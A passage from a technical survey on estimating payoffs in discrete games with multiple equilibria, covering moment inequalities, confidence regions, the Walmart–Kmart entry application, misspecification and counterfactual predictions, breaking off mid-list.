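Mixed strategies make the problem harder, because an equilibrium then gives a list of outcome probabilities instead of a single outcome. For each value of the shocks, Beresteanu and colleagues define a set $Q_\theta$ that contains one such list for every equilibrium, pure or mixed. A selection rule picks one list from $Q_\theta$ for each value of the shocks, and averaging these lists over the shocks gives the outcome probabilities for the population. The averages from all possible selection rules form a convex set, known as the Aumann expectation. The parameter $\theta$ belongs to the sharp identified set exactly when the observed probabilities $P$ lie in this set.

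A point lies in a closed convex set if it does not extend beyond the set in any direction. The condition is therefore

$$w^\top P\le E\Big[\max_{q\in Q_\theta}w^\top q\Big]\quad\text{for every direction } w.$$

To check this condition, the researcher maximises the difference between its two sides over all directions of length at most one, which is a convex optimisation problem. When players use only pure strategies, the researcher needs to check only directions whose entries are all zero or one, and these reproduce the inequalities for sets of outcomes.

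In the two-firm game with revenues of 0.8 and 0.4, each ambiguous market also has a mixed equilibrium. Firm 1 enters with probability $(0.8-c_2)/0.4$, which makes firm 2 indifferent, and firm 2 enters with probability $(0.8-c_1)/0.4$, which makes firm 1 indifferent. On average, both firms enter in a quarter of the ambiguous markets, and neither enters in another quarter. If the firms always play this equilibrium when it exists, both enter in 20% of all markets, compared with 16% under pure equilibria, and neither enters in 8%, compared with 4%.

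Suppose that the data show both firms in 20% of markets, neither in 4% and each alone in 38%. These frequencies satisfy all 14 inequalities for sets of outcomes, but the model cannot produce them. Both firms enter 20% of markets only if they play the mixed equilibrium in every ambiguous market, and 8% of markets would then have neither firm. The frequencies violate the convex-set condition in the direction that compares "both" with "neither". "Both" can exceed "neither" by at most 14.7 percentage points, and here the difference is 16. Galichon and Henry describe a class of games in which the inequalities for sets of outcomes remain sufficient with mixed strategies, but this example shows that the entry game is not in that class.

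### Comparing the chosen action with an alternative

The methods so far require a model of the shocks and a search for all equilibria. *Moment Inequalities and Their Application* (Pakes, Porter and colleagues, 2011) avoids both by starting from the observation that a player who chose an action expected a payoff at least as high as the alternatives would give. This is true in every equilibrium, so the method does not depend on how an equilibrium is selected.

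Let $d_i$ be the action that player $i$ chose, $d'$ an alternative, and $J_i$ the information that the player had. Writing $\Delta\pi_i(d_i,d')$ for the difference in profit between the two actions, the assumption of optimal choice is

$$E\big[\Delta\pi_i(d_i,d')\mid J_i\big]\ge0.$$

The researcher does not need to know what is in $J_i$. Players may have private information about their rivals or none at all. The assumption can also allow choices that are only close to optimal, if the researcher specifies how close.

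A second assumption, that changing $i$'s action does not change the rivals' actions or the other determinants of profit, lets the researcher calculate the profit from the alternative. This assumption is natural when everyone moves simultaneously. If something does respond, the researcher has to model the response. In the study's application, banks choose how many cash machines to install, and interest rates depend on that number, so the calculation must include the interest rate that would follow from a different choice.

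The third assumption concerns errors. The researcher's measure of the profit difference, $\Delta r_i(d_i,d';\theta)$, differs from the true one at the true parameters:

$$\Delta\pi_i=\Delta r_i+\nu_{1i}+\nu_{2i}.$$

The first error, $\nu_1$, includes measurement error and events the player could not foresee. It averages zero given what the player knew, so it causes no bias. The second error, $\nu_2$, is something the player knew but the researcher does not observe, such as an unusually cheap site. Because players act on it, its average among those who made a particular choice is generally not zero.

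In an example with invented numbers, half of all banks pay 7 to install a machine and half pay 13, so the average cost is 10. A bank's first machine brings in 8 and its second would bring in 5. The low-cost banks install one machine and the high-cost banks install none. The researcher knows the revenues and wants to bound the average cost.

Every bank could have installed one more machine and chose not to. The next machine would have brought in 5 for the low-cost banks and 8 for the high-cost banks, so the average cost must be at least 6.5. This bound is valid because it averages over all banks, and differences in cost cancel out. A researcher cannot derive an upper bound for all banks the same way, because only the low-cost banks have a machine to remove. Their last machine must have brought in at least what it cost, so their average cost is at most 8. Applying that limit to all banks gives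 an interval from 6.5 to 8, which excludes the true average of 10, and a larger sample does not correct the error.

Pakes and colleagues therefore require that the players' known errors do not push the average inequality the wrong way. With nonnegative weights $h_i(d')$ that depend on what players know, the inequality for estimation is

$$E\Big[\sum_i\sum_{d'}h_i(d')\,\Delta r_i(d_i,d';\theta)\Big]\ge0,$$

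and it is valid if the same weighted average of $\nu_2$ is at most zero. (When the weights depend on information that only rivals have, a further condition on $\nu_1$ is necessary.) The condition holds if $\nu_2$ is absent, or if the researcher chooses comparisons in which it cancels.

Matching firms is one way to cancel an unobserved cost. Suppose that every firm in a market faces the same entry cost, which the firms know and the researcher does not. Expected revenue from entry is at least this cost for a firm that entered and at most this cost for a firm that stayed out. Adding the two inequalities removes the cost and shows that the entrant expected at least as much revenue as the other firm expected to earn by entering. The comparison therefore gives no information about the level of the cost. One firm's decision may also reflect information that the other lacked, and so be correlated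 with the other's forecasting error. Assuming that both firms have the same information avoids this problem.

The same device works for patients who choose hospitals. If two patients have the same condition but choose different hospitals, the researcher can imagine them swapping. Each hospital's unobserved quality for that condition then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out, and the researcher can still learn from the data how much patients mind distance or price.

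This approach replaces the entry models' assumptions about the distribution of shocks with assumptions about which unobserved factors players knew. Ciliberto and Tamer assume that firms observe everything about each other's profits, and that the researcher knows the shocks' distribution up to a few parameters. Pakes and colleagues assume neither, but they have to find comparisons in which $\nu_2$ does not bias the estimates. Neither set of assumptions implies the other, and which is more credible depends on whether unobserved differences between players or mistaken expectations matter more in the application.

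### Repeated play of one mixed equilibrium

In the entry models, each market has its own shocks. If the same two players instead repeat one mixed equilibrium of a fixed game, the selection rule is not a problem, because the observer only needs payoffs that rationalise the equilibrium played. Barbara and colleagues ask how many observations it takes to estimate the set of these feasible payoffs within a Hausdorff distance $h$, with probability at least $1-\gamma$. In their setting, each player has $n$ actions and all payoffs lie between −1 and 1.

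Without further assumptions, no number of observations guarantees an accurate estimate of the set of feasible payoffs. A player who uses U with probability 0.001 must be indifferent between U and D, whereas a player who never uses U may get a much lower payoff from U than from D. The feasible sets in the two cases are far apart, but in 37% of samples of 1,000 rounds, the first player never uses U. For any fixed number of rounds, lowering the probability of U makes the two cases arbitrarily hard to distinguish.

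The problem becomes solvable if every action in use has a probability of at least some known $\pi_{\min}$. The number of observations required is then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{\log\big(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\big)}+\frac{n+\log(1/\gamma)}{h^2}.$$

The first term is the number of rounds needed to see every action that the players use. An action with probability 0.01, for example, has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 300 rounds. The second term is the number of rounds needed to estimate the frequencies. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, and that a simple method achieves it, both for zero-sum games and for games in general. The method computes the observed frequencies and returns every payoff table for which they are an equilibrium.

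If the players only reach an ε-equilibrium, with a known ε above zero, no minimum probability is necessary. The required number of observations is of order

$$\frac{n+\log(1/\gamma)}{h^2\,\varepsilon}$$

when $h$ is small. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes ten times as many observations. The reason lies in actions that players use with a probability $\pi$ of about ε. Such an action can be worse than the best one by roughly $\varepsilon/\pi$, so the observer has to know $\pi$ within a small percentage, and rare actions take many rounds to measure that precisely.

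These results guarantee that the estimated set is close to the true feasible set with probability $1-\gamma$, but they do not guarantee coverage, because the estimated set may not contain the true payoffs. In the penalty game, the true scoring rates make the observed frequencies an equilibrium only if the kicker goes left in exactly 23/60 of the kicks and the keeper in exactly 5/12. This is impossible unless the number of kicks is a multiple of 60, and with 6,000 kicks it happens with a probability of about 0.01%. The estimated set therefore almost never contains the true payoffs, although it approaches the true feasible set as the number of kicks grows.

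Widening the estimated set by a bound on its error would give a region that covers the whole feasible set at a chosen confidence level, though Barbara and colleagues do not construct one. Their proof for exact equilibria shows that, once all the actions in use have appeared, the error in one player's payoffs is at most four times the sum of the absolute errors in the other player's frequencies. With 1,000 kicks and Hoeffding's inequality at the 95% level for both players, this bound is about 0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1.

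### Play that favours better actions without always choosing the best

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, study zero-sum games with a different model of behaviour. Each player's payoff includes an entropy bonus, as in the algorithm of Xiang and colleagues, but here the bonus does not shrink over time. The solution, called a quantal response equilibrium, gives every action a positive probability and gives better actions more. If $A$ is the row player's payoff matrix, $p$ and $q$ are the two mixtures, and $\eta$ is a known number that measures how strongly players respond to payoffs, the row player's probabilities satisfy

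$$(Aq)_i-(Aq)_1=\frac1\eta\ln\frac{p_i}{p_1}.$$

Under the new model, we can infer the size of payoff differences from action frequencies. If the kicker goes left 38.3% of the time and $\eta=10$, going right must give an expected scoring chance 4.8 percentage points higher than going left. In a Nash equilibrium, the same frequency would imply no difference. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the assumed model and on $\eta$. The new model does rule out a payoff table of all zeros, unless all actions are equally frequent.

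The column player's probabilities satisfy similar equations. If the players have $k$ and $l$ actions, there are $k+l-2$ equations, usually far fewer than the $kl$ payoffs. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that the payoffs are known linear functions of a parameter vector $\theta$. If the rank of the equations' coefficient matrix is high enough to determine every component of $\theta$, the payoffs are uniquely identified. Otherwise many parameter vectors fit equally well, and a limit on the length of $\theta$ keeps the identified set bounded.

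For the second case they propose a "confidence set" containing every $\theta$ within this limit for which the squared errors in the equations, with observed frequencies in place of true ones, sum to at most a threshold $\kappa$. They show that if $\kappa$ is proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of observations, the Hausdorff distance between this set and the identified set shrinks at the rate $N^{-1/2}$.

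Coverage depends on the constant $\kappa$ in the threshold. Liao and colleagues give a formula for $\kappa$ that guarantees coverage of the whole identified set whenever the errors in the frequencies stay within stated limits. A researcher could derive those limits from a chosen confidence level, but the formula also contains the smallest true probability of any action, which is unknown. The researcher could use a lower confidence bound on that probability instead, but the resulting set would be larger.

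The experiments use the threshold $\kappa=1000/N$, which involves no confidence level. The squared errors at the true parameters also shrink in proportion to $1/N$, so the coverage settles at a value that depends on the unknown game, and more data does not move it towards 95%. Suppose both players have six equally likely actions and $\eta=0.5$, as in one of the experiments. Noise in the logarithms alone then makes the squared errors sum to about $480/N$ on average, which is below the threshold. If the action used as one player's point of comparison had a probability of only 0.02, the average would exceed $1300/N$, and the set would often miss the true parameters.

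The experiments measure how close one parameter vector from the set is to the true one, not how often the set contains the true one. In a partially identified game with six actions per player, the estimated payoffs did not converge to the true payoffs, but the predicted behaviour converged to the true behaviour. Similarly, in a version for games played over several periods, increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 reduced the error in predicted play by about two-thirds but the error in the payoffs by only about 40%.

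## Confidence regions for payoff parameters

With a finite number of markets, the researcher knows the outcome probabilities only approximately. A confidence region for the payoff parameters must therefore allow for sampling error as well as the unknown equilibrium selection rule.

### A criterion that is zero on the identified set

Chernozhukov, Hong and Tamer (2006), in *Estimation and Confidence Regions for Parameter Sets in Econometric Models*, developed the standard construction. It starts from a criterion $Q(\theta)$ that is zero when the parameters $\theta$ satisfy all the model's restrictions and positive otherwise. For moment inequalities, $Q$ can be the sum of the squared violations, each divided by its variance. The researcher computes the sample version $Q_n$ and keeps every parameter value at which it is small:

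$$C_n(c)=\{\theta:\ n\,Q_n(\theta)\le c\}.$$

As with equilibrium sets, the right cutoff for 95% coverage of the whole identified set $\Theta_I$ is the 95% quantile of the largest value of $nQ_n$ on that set.

In the coordination game from Galichon and Henry, the only restriction is that the probability that both firms enter is at most $\theta^2$. Suppose both enter in 100 of 400 markets. Apart from scaling, the criterion is the squared amount by which the observed 25% exceeds $\theta^2$, or zero if it does not. The criterion is largest at the lower end of the identified set, and the cutoff amounts to 1.645 standard errors. The confidence region runs from 0.46 to 1, while the estimated identified set runs from 0.50 to 1.

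In most games, the quantile depends on $\Theta_I$, which is unknown. Chernozhukov, Hong and Tamer replace it with a preliminary region that uses a slowly growing cutoff such as $\ln n$. They recompute the largest value of the criterion over this region in many subsamples and take the 95% quantile of these values. One or two rounds gave good coverage in their simulations with 1,000 and 2,000 observations.

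A confidence region that only has to cover the true parameter can be smaller than one that has to cover the whole identified set. In the entry game with monopoly revenues of 0.8, the identified set for the duopoly revenues is the curve $d_1d_2=0.16$ with $d_1$ between 0.32 and 0.50. In the middle of the curve, only the share of markets with both firms matters, and the cutoff for testing one point is 3.84. At each end, an inequality for single entrants also binds, and the cutoff rises to about 5.2. Covering the entire curve requires a cutoff of about 6.2. Covering the true parameter is usually enough for statements about payoffs, since the firms have one true pair of revenues.

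### Inference on one coefficient

Researchers often want an interval for a single coefficient, such as the effect of a rival's entry on profit. The simplest method is to project the joint region onto that coefficient, as one would for a single probability in an equilibrium. The interval keeps the region's coverage but is usually wider than necessary. Suppose the data identify ten coefficients exactly and their estimates are approximately normal. Projecting the usual 95% ellipsoid gives each coefficient a margin of 4.28 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval. With 18 coefficients, the margin is 5.37.

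A sharper method tests one value $b$ of the coefficient at a time, choosing the other parameters to fit as well as possible:

$$T_n(b)=\min_{\theta:\ \theta_1=b}\ n\,Q_n(\theta).$$

If $b$ is the true value, this minimum cannot exceed the criterion at the true parameter vector, so it needs a lower cutoff than the joint test. That cutoff is difficult to find because the minimum's distribution depends on which values of the other parameters fit almost equally well and on how slack the inequalities are at those values.

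In *Inference for Subvectors and Other Functions of Partially Identified Models Defined by Moment Inequalities*, Bugni, Canay and Shi (2017) approximate the distribution of the minimised criterion in two ways. The first repeats the minimisation in each bootstrap sample, but only over parameter values that nearly minimise the original criterion. The second searches more widely but penalises values that fit the original data badly. They keep the smaller of the two results from each bootstrap sample, and the 95% quantile of these is a uniformly valid cutoff under their conditions.

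*Confidence Intervals for Projections of Partially Identified Parameters* (Kaido, Molinari and Stoye, 2019) also uses projection, but with a lower cutoff. It calibrates the cutoff at each candidate $\theta$ so that the interval for the coefficient has 95% coverage, even if the joint region does not. The bootstrap replaces the inequalities with linear approximations around $\theta$. It then finds the smallest cutoff at which, in 95% of draws, the relaxed inequalities still allow some parameter vector with the same value of the coefficient. Linear programs can check this condition quickly, but the method still has to search over $\theta$.

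### From choice probabilities to payoffs

In a discrete game with a finite number of market types, all the sampling error comes from the estimated outcome probabilities. Koh (2023), in *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games*, uses this to separate the statistics from the economics. The first step constructs a convex confidence set $\Phi_n$ for the outcome probabilities, such as one interval for each probability, with all the intervals holding at once. The region for payoffs is then

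$$\bigcup_{\phi\in\Phi_n}\Theta_I(\phi),$$

where $\Theta_I(\phi)$ is the identified set if the true outcome probabilities are $\phi$. As when projecting a payoff region onto equilibria, the result covers the whole identified set whenever $\Phi_n$ contains the true probabilities.

The researcher can avoid calculating the union directly by checking each candidate $\theta$ separately. A solver searches for outcome probabilities in $\Phi_n$ and a selection rule that are consistent with each other and with equilibrium. Both enter the conditions linearly, so the problem is convex, and it is linear if $\Phi_n$ consists of intervals.

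Suppose that, in a sample of 1,000 markets, both firms enter in 16%, neither enters in 4% and each enters alone in 40%, exactly the frequencies of the entry game. Normal intervals for the four frequencies, with a Bonferroni correction, have margins of 2.9 percentage points for both firms entering and 3.9 for each firm entering alone. They imply a range of 0.26 to 0.55 for $d_1$. An interval designed for $d_1$ alone, which moves each end of its estimated range out by 1.645 standard errors, is 0.28 to 0.53.

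In 2015, Henry, Méango and Queyranne introduced a combinatorial bootstrap in *Combinatorial Approach to Inference in Partially Identified Incomplete Structural Models*. It resamples the outcome frequencies to find lower bounds on the probabilities of all sets of outcomes at once, then uses combinatorial optimisation to search for a violated inequality. This reduces computation by avoiding a separate bootstrap for every candidate parameter.

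Aradillas-Lopez and Rosen (2022), in *Inference in Ordered Response Games with Complete Information*, study games whose actions have a natural order, such as how many stores to open. They add up the estimated violations of the model's inequalities over market characteristics, standardise the total and compare it with a fixed chi-squared cutoff. This requires no resampling, but the researcher must choose a small threshold for deciding when an inequality counts as violated.

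With 100 potential entrants, there are about $10^{30}$ possible outcomes, and even a shortened list of inequalities is out of reach. Li and Henry (2026), in *Indirect Inference in Incomplete and Partially Identified Econometric Models*, summarise the data with a simple auxiliary model, such as a linear regression of entry on market characteristics. The regression need not be correct. Its coefficients $\beta$ satisfy equations of the form $E[s(Y|X;\beta)]=0$, and the method checks whether any selection rule could make the game satisfy them too. The smallest possible violation at a candidate $\theta$ is

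$$L_n(\theta,\beta)=\max_{\|\lambda\|\le1}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n E\Big[\min_{y\in G_\theta(U,X_i)}\lambda^{\top}s(y|X_i;\beta)\Big],$$

where $G_\theta(U,X_i)$ is the set of pure equilibria in a market with characteristics $X_i$ and unobserved shocks $U$. The number of unknowns in $\lambda$ depends on the size of the regression and not on the number of outcomes.

For $\theta$ in the identified set, $L_n$ is zero when $\beta$ takes its population value. The estimated regression coefficients contain error, so the test rejects $\theta$ only if $L_n$ exceeds a cutoff. Because $L_n$ can have kinks, the ordinary bootstrap may fail, as it does for regret when deviations tie. Li and Henry use numerical derivatives to obtain valid cutoffs. With 5,000 observations and 500 resampling draws, testing one parameter value in the 100-firm game took about 1 to 3 seconds on a single processor thread.

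The region is valid but may be larger than necessary, because it uses only the information that the regression captures. Adding rivals' characteristics to the regressions substantially shortened the intervals for the competition parameters. Researchers can therefore see what information the method uses more easily than when they select a few inequalities from a very long list.

### Walmart and Kmart

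Koh (2026), in *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information*, makes the computation easier by keeping only one inequality for each outcome and market type, the upper bound on that outcome's probability. If the firms' own shocks are independent and logistic, this bound is a product of familiar logit formulas. For entry by both firms in a market with characteristics $x_1$ and $x_2$, the condition is

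$$P(\text{both}\mid x)\le F(x_1^\top\beta_1+\Delta_1)\,F(x_2^\top\beta_2+\Delta_2),\qquad F(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the effect of the rival's entry on firm $i$. The logarithm of the right-hand side is concave in the parameters, so convex optimisation finds the ends of each projection interval without a grid search. A demand shock shared by both firms adds one integral, and the researcher repeats the calculation for different sizes of the shock.

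The application covers entry by Walmart and Kmart in 2,065 U.S. counties. Walmart was present in 48% of them and Kmart in 19%. Koh sorted the counties into 40 types by population, retail sales, urban share, region and distance from Benton, Arkansas, and replaced the true outcome probabilities in the inequalities with simultaneously valid lower confidence bounds. The table compares the resulting 99% intervals with an approximation to the sharp region and with ordinary estimates that assume the more profitable firm moves first.

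| Effect on entry profit | One inequality per outcome | Sharp region, approximated | More profitable firm first (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.92 to 1.73 | 1.16 to 1.63 | 1.34 (0.06) |
| Retail sales per person | −0.02 to 1.74 | 0.42 to 1.37 | 1.16 (0.08) |
| Urban share | 0.02 to 2.44 | 0.88 to 2.07 | 1.38 (0.13) |
| Distance from Benton (Walmart) | −1.41 to −0.26 | −1.10 to −0.40 | −0.86 (0.08) |
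| Rival's entry | −0.95 to 0.00 | −0.86 to −0.10 | −0.12 (0.05) |
| Computing time | 112 seconds | 3.9 hours | Not reported |

The effects are measured in standard deviations of the unobserved part of profit. The first method establishes that population attracts entry and that distance from Benton deters Walmart. It cannot rule out that competition has no effect, because the interval for this effect, which the model restricts to be zero or negative, reaches zero. The approximate sharp region excludes zero, but its intervals are the ranges of 10 million parameter values accepted in a numerical search. The search may have missed the edges of the region, so the intervals could be too short.

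The ordinary estimate suggests that competition matters little, but both regions include effects seven or eight times as large. The assumption about who moves first may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that the ordinary model has no shared demand shock. Unobserved demand that attracts both firms to the same counties can hide the effect of competition, and the regions allow for this.

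### Error from simulated probabilities

Simulating the equilibrium probabilities, as Ciliberto and Tamer do, adds a second source of error. In the entry game, the share of markets with both firms has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points in a sample of 1,000 markets. If the researcher estimates the model's probability of 16% from 100 simulated markets, the simulation standard error is 3.7 points. With 10,000 simulated markets, it falls to 0.37 points, and simulation raises the combined standard error by only about 5%.

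Simulation error can also shift the boundary of the region. Suppose ten inequalities imply the same upper bound on a parameter, and their simulated versions have independent errors with standard error $s$. The lowest simulated bound determines the upper end of the estimated set, which is on average $1.54s$ too low. Kaido, Li and Rysman (2018), in *Moment Inequalities in the Context of Simulated and Predicted Variables*, show that this kind of bias can affect the boundary to first order. In ordinary estimation with moment equalities, simulation mainly increases the variance.

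In a simulated entry game, Kaido and colleagues found that coverage fell far below the stated level when some market types had few observations and the researcher used few simulation draws, especially with many inequalities. Their method replaces the criterion with a smooth approximation, corrects its bias and bootstraps the result. It kept coverage close to the stated level and was often less conservative than existing corrections. The same problem arises when the inequalities contain profits predicted from an estimated demand model.

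### Selection that varies across markets

The cutoffs so far assume that outcomes in different markets are like independent draws, or at least that their frequencies converge as the sample grows. This is a strong assumption about selection, because a researcher who does not know how firms select an equilibrium in one market has little basis for assuming that they do so independently, or in the same way, in every other market. Epstein, Kaido and Seo (2016) drop the assumption in *Robust Confidence Regions for Incomplete Models*.

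The usual methods can fail when selection in some markets depends on outcomes in others. Suppose an outcome has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on selection, and firms choose it in ambiguous markets whenever unambiguous markets have produced it more often than expected, and avoid it otherwise. Chance and selection then push the observed frequency in the same direction, above 0.6 in some samples and below 0.4 in others. A researcher who assumes independent markets finds the frequency close to one bound, ignores the other and uses the one-sided cutoff of 1.645. Each bound can then be wrongly rejected in up to 5% of samples, for a total of nearly 10%.

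Epstein and colleagues instead base the cutoff on the worst possible selection. Let $\nu_\theta(A)$ be the probability that all of a market's equilibria lie in a set of outcomes $A$, and let $F_n(A)$ be the observed frequency of $A$ in $n$ markets. The region contains every $\theta$ that satisfies

$$\nu_\theta(A)-F_n(A)\le c_\theta\sqrt{\frac{\nu_\theta(A)\,(1-\nu_\theta(A))}{n}}$$

for every set $A$ on a chosen list. The observed outcome must lie in $A$ whenever all the equilibria do. The frequency of $A$ is therefore at least the frequency of such markets, whatever the selection rule. That second frequency depends only on the firms' shocks, which the model assumes to be independent across markets, so the ordinary central limit theorem applies to it. The cutoff $c_\theta$ comes from a normal distribution whose covariances follow from the model, and the method has no tuning parameters.

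In simulations with probability bounds of 0.4 and 0.6 and a selection rule like the one above, the robust region covered the true parameters in 96.9% of samples of 65,536 markets each. Regions using the methods of Andrews and Soares and of Andrews and Barwick covered them in 91.8% and 92.5%. With 100 markets and independent selection, the robust region was modestly larger, with an average area of 0.360 compared with 0.340 and 0.326 for the other two, and the gap was smaller in larger samples. However, the robust method does not apply to mixed strategies, and its regions are probably larger than necessary if the researcher has good reason to restrict how selection varies.

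In *Universal Inference for Incomplete Discrete Choice Models*, Kaido and Zhang (2025) also let the selection rule differ between markets, and their test is valid at any sample size. They estimate the parameters from one half of the data and use the other half to compare the fit of this estimate with the best fit under the null hypothesis. Since each parameter value allows many outcome distributions, they build the likelihood from the pair of distributions that is hardest to tell apart. Under the null hypothesis, the expected likelihood ratio is at most one for every selection rule, so by Markov's inequality the ratio exceeds 20 in at most 5% of samples.

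The cutoff of 20 requires no simulation or moment selection. The null hypothesis can fix just one coefficient, so the test gives an interval for that coefficient without first constructing a joint region. Kaido and Zhang acknowledge that splitting the sample and using such a general inequality reduces power somewhat.

Some data sets contain only a few games with many players, such as students in several schools who influence each other's behaviour. Song (2018), in *Econometric Inference on Large Bayesian Games with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, bases inference on having many players rather than many games. In the model, players have private information and may hold different beliefs about one another, so an action that was optimal when chosen can look wrong once everyone's information is known.

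Song bounds this possible loss, called hindsight regret, without knowing the players' beliefs, and relaxes the equilibrium inequalities by the bound. The resulting regions are valid regardless of how the players select an equilibrium, even if different schools have different equilibria. They are informative mainly when each player has little influence on any other player, because the bound is small in that case. In Song's simulations, ignoring hindsight regret generally made the inference invalid.

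### When the model is wrong

If no parameter value satisfies all the restrictions, the identified set is empty. Andrews, Berry and Jia (2004) point out in *Confidence Regions for Parameters in Discrete Games with Multiple Equilibria* that sampling error can also leave the estimated set empty when the model is correct. An empty confidence region is stronger evidence against the model. If the model is correct, a 95% region omits the true parameter in at most 5% of samples, so it is empty in at most 5% of samples.

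This warning can disappear if the researcher subtracts the smallest value of $Q_n$ from the criterion. Chernozhukov, Hong and Tamer suggest this adjustment because it often increases power, but it always keeps the best-fitting parameter value in the region, even if that value fits badly. The smallest value of the original criterion is therefore worth reporting as well.

In Koh's 2023 study of McDonald's and Burger King, the size of the set of payoff parameters depends heavily on what the researcher assumes each chain knew about its own and its rival's profits. The researcher cannot observe this information directly. Popular assumptions about it were too strong for any parameters to fit, so the set was empty, while assuming nothing gave a set too large to be useful. Koh obtained an informative set by assuming that McDonald's knew its own profit shocks and that Burger King might have known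 nothing.

A less severe error can make the region small instead of empty. Suppose a parameter lies between two means, 0.40 and 0.60, and the researcher estimates each with a standard error of 0.02. With margins of 1.645 standard errors, a typical region runs from 0.37 to 0.63. Now suppose a wrong assumption changes the lower bound to 0.50 and the upper bound to 0.48. No value satisfies both bounds, but with the same margins a typical region runs from about 0.47 to 0.51. This region is less than a fifth as wide as the correct one, so the estimate looks much more precise.

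Even a very large sample may not reveal the mistake. In the earlier example of banks and cash machines, the true average cost was 10. If a bank's first machine brings in 7.2 and its second would bring in 6.8, wrongly applying the low-cost banks' upper bound to all banks gives a range of 7.0 to 7.2. This range is narrow and not empty, but its upper end is 2.8 below the true average.

Using only some of the inequalities can also hide a misspecified model. In *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (2024), Li, Kédagni and Mourifié show that when the full set of restrictions is incompatible with the data, different subsets of the restrictions can each give a nonempty set of parameter values, yet these sets can contradict each other. A researcher who reports only one of them would miss the contradiction. Koh's fast method for the Walmart data uses only a subset of the inequalities, and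 Koh advises labelling the results as non-sharp and interpreting them with care.

The same paper's second application shows that a narrow region can be hard to interpret. It covers McDonald's, Burger King and Wendy's in 55,158 urban census tracts, has 18 parameters, and took 79 minutes on six parallel processes. The 99% interval for the effect of one additional eating place on McDonald's profits is 0.057 to 0.062. However, the model fits only if the correlation between the chains' unobserved profits is at least 0.96. Koh attributes this high correlation to local demand that attracts all three chains.

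The simplified data may also contribute to the narrow intervals. The number of eating places ranges from 0 to 311 across tracts, but the analysis reduces it to two values, so the shared shock must account for the remaining differences in demand within each group. Repeating the analysis with finer groups would show whether the intervals depend on this simplification.

*Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* instead targets the parameter values that fit best, which exist even if the model is wrong. As Li and Henry describe the approach, it replaces the observed distribution of outcomes with the closest one that the model can produce. The best-fitting values need not be the firms' true payoffs, so a narrow confidence region around them is evidence about the model's best approximation to the data.

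## Equilibrium predictions for changed games

Researchers usually infer payoffs to predict what players would do if the game changed. They may want to know which routes airlines would serve after a subsidy, or whether some routes would lose all their flights if one carrier left. Economists call the changed game a counterfactual game. Solving it with uncertain payoffs again leaves the equilibria uncertain, and there is no record of play in the new game to narrow the possibilities.

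### A subsidy in the entry game

Suppose that in the entry game where both firms have monopoly revenues of 0.8, the government pays 0.1 to every firm that enters. Before the subsidy, firm 1 entered 56% of markets.

If the researcher knows that both duopoly revenues are 0.4, firm 1 is certain to enter 54% of markets after the subsidy. In another 16%, either firm could be the only entrant. With pure strategies, firm 1's predicted entry rate therefore ranges from 54% to 70%, even though the payoffs are known exactly. Its entry rate could fall if firm 2 were the entrant in all the markets where either firm could enter alone.

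A researcher who has only the exact outcome frequencies knows that $d_1$ is between 0.32 and 0.50 and that $d_2=0.16/d_1$. Solving the subsidised game for every such pair gives a range of 47% to 77%. With a sample of 1,000 markets and the simultaneous frequency intervals from the earlier example, the range is 41% to 80%.

Kline and Tamer's *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* distinguishes four sources of uncertainty in such a prediction, all present here. Multiple equilibria produce the range of 54%–70%. Partial identification of the payoffs widens it to 47%–77%, and sampling error widens it further to 41%–80%. The fourth source is the firms' costs, which the researcher never observes, so a prediction for an individual market can only be a probability. Sampling error adds the least to the range, so collecting more data would not narrow it much.

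Some changes are much easier to predict. If firm 2 left the industry, firm 1 would enter exactly 80% of markets, because its monopoly revenue is known and it would have no rival.

### The union over a confidence region

The direct frequentist method is to solve the changed game for every parameter value in a confidence region. Let $\Psi(\theta)$ be the set of predictions that are possible at $\theta$ under any selection rule, and let $C_n$ be a 95% confidence region for the parameters. The region for the prediction is

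$$D_n=\bigcup_{\theta\in C_n}\Psi(\theta).$$

With probability at least 95%, $D_n$ covers every prediction possible at the true payoffs, by the same projection argument as for equilibrium sets. $D_n$ is valid in finite samples or uniformly whenever $C_n$ is. If $C_n$ covers the whole identified set, $D_n$ covers every prediction consistent with the population data. When the prediction is an average over market characteristics whose distribution is estimated, $C_n$ must also allow for the error in estimating that distribution.

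The union can be very wide. *Counterfactual Analysis under Partial Identification Using Locally Robust Refinement* (2019) likewise describes the identified set for a prediction as the result of combining every possible payoff function with every possible selection rule, and warns that it can be too large to be useful in practice. Projecting from a joint confidence region adds more width, as it does for a single coefficient.

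The union also doesn't use the information in the data about selection. If $d_1=0.32$, the observed frequencies imply that firm 1 entered every ambiguous market. But the lower end of the 47% to 77% range combines this value of $d_1$ with a selection rule that gives every ambiguous market to firm 2 after the subsidy.

Suppose instead that selection depends only on net profits, so that subsidised firms behave like unsubsidised firms whose costs are 0.1 lower. Firm 1's entry rate is then $0.58+0.1d_1$, which lies between 61% and 63%. This assumption shrinks the range from 31 percentage points to less than two, but the researcher cannot test it before the subsidy exists.

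### Kline and Tamer's predictive distribution set

Kline and Tamer organise the calculation around what they call the counterfactual predictive distribution set. The researcher first specifies the new game: its players, actions and payoff functions, the distribution of market characteristics and shocks, and a solution concept such as Nash equilibrium. The researcher also chooses an outcome of interest $t(u,s)$, such as the number of entrants or total profits, which can depend on the payoffs $u$ and the solution $s$. The construction then runs as follows:

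1. Fix a parameter value $\theta$, draw payoffs $u$ from the distribution it implies, and find the set $S(u)$ of all solutions. Each solution is a probability distribution over combinations of actions.
2. Add all mixtures of these solutions, since selection may be random. This gives the convex hull, $\operatorname{co}S(u)$.
3. Calculate the outcome for every member, which gives the set $T(u)=\{t(u,s):s\in\operatorname{co}S(u)\}$.
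4. Repeat this for many draws of $u$. The result is a distribution over sets of outcomes, $P_\theta(T(u))$.
5. Collect these distributions for all parameter values in the identified set $\Theta_I$.

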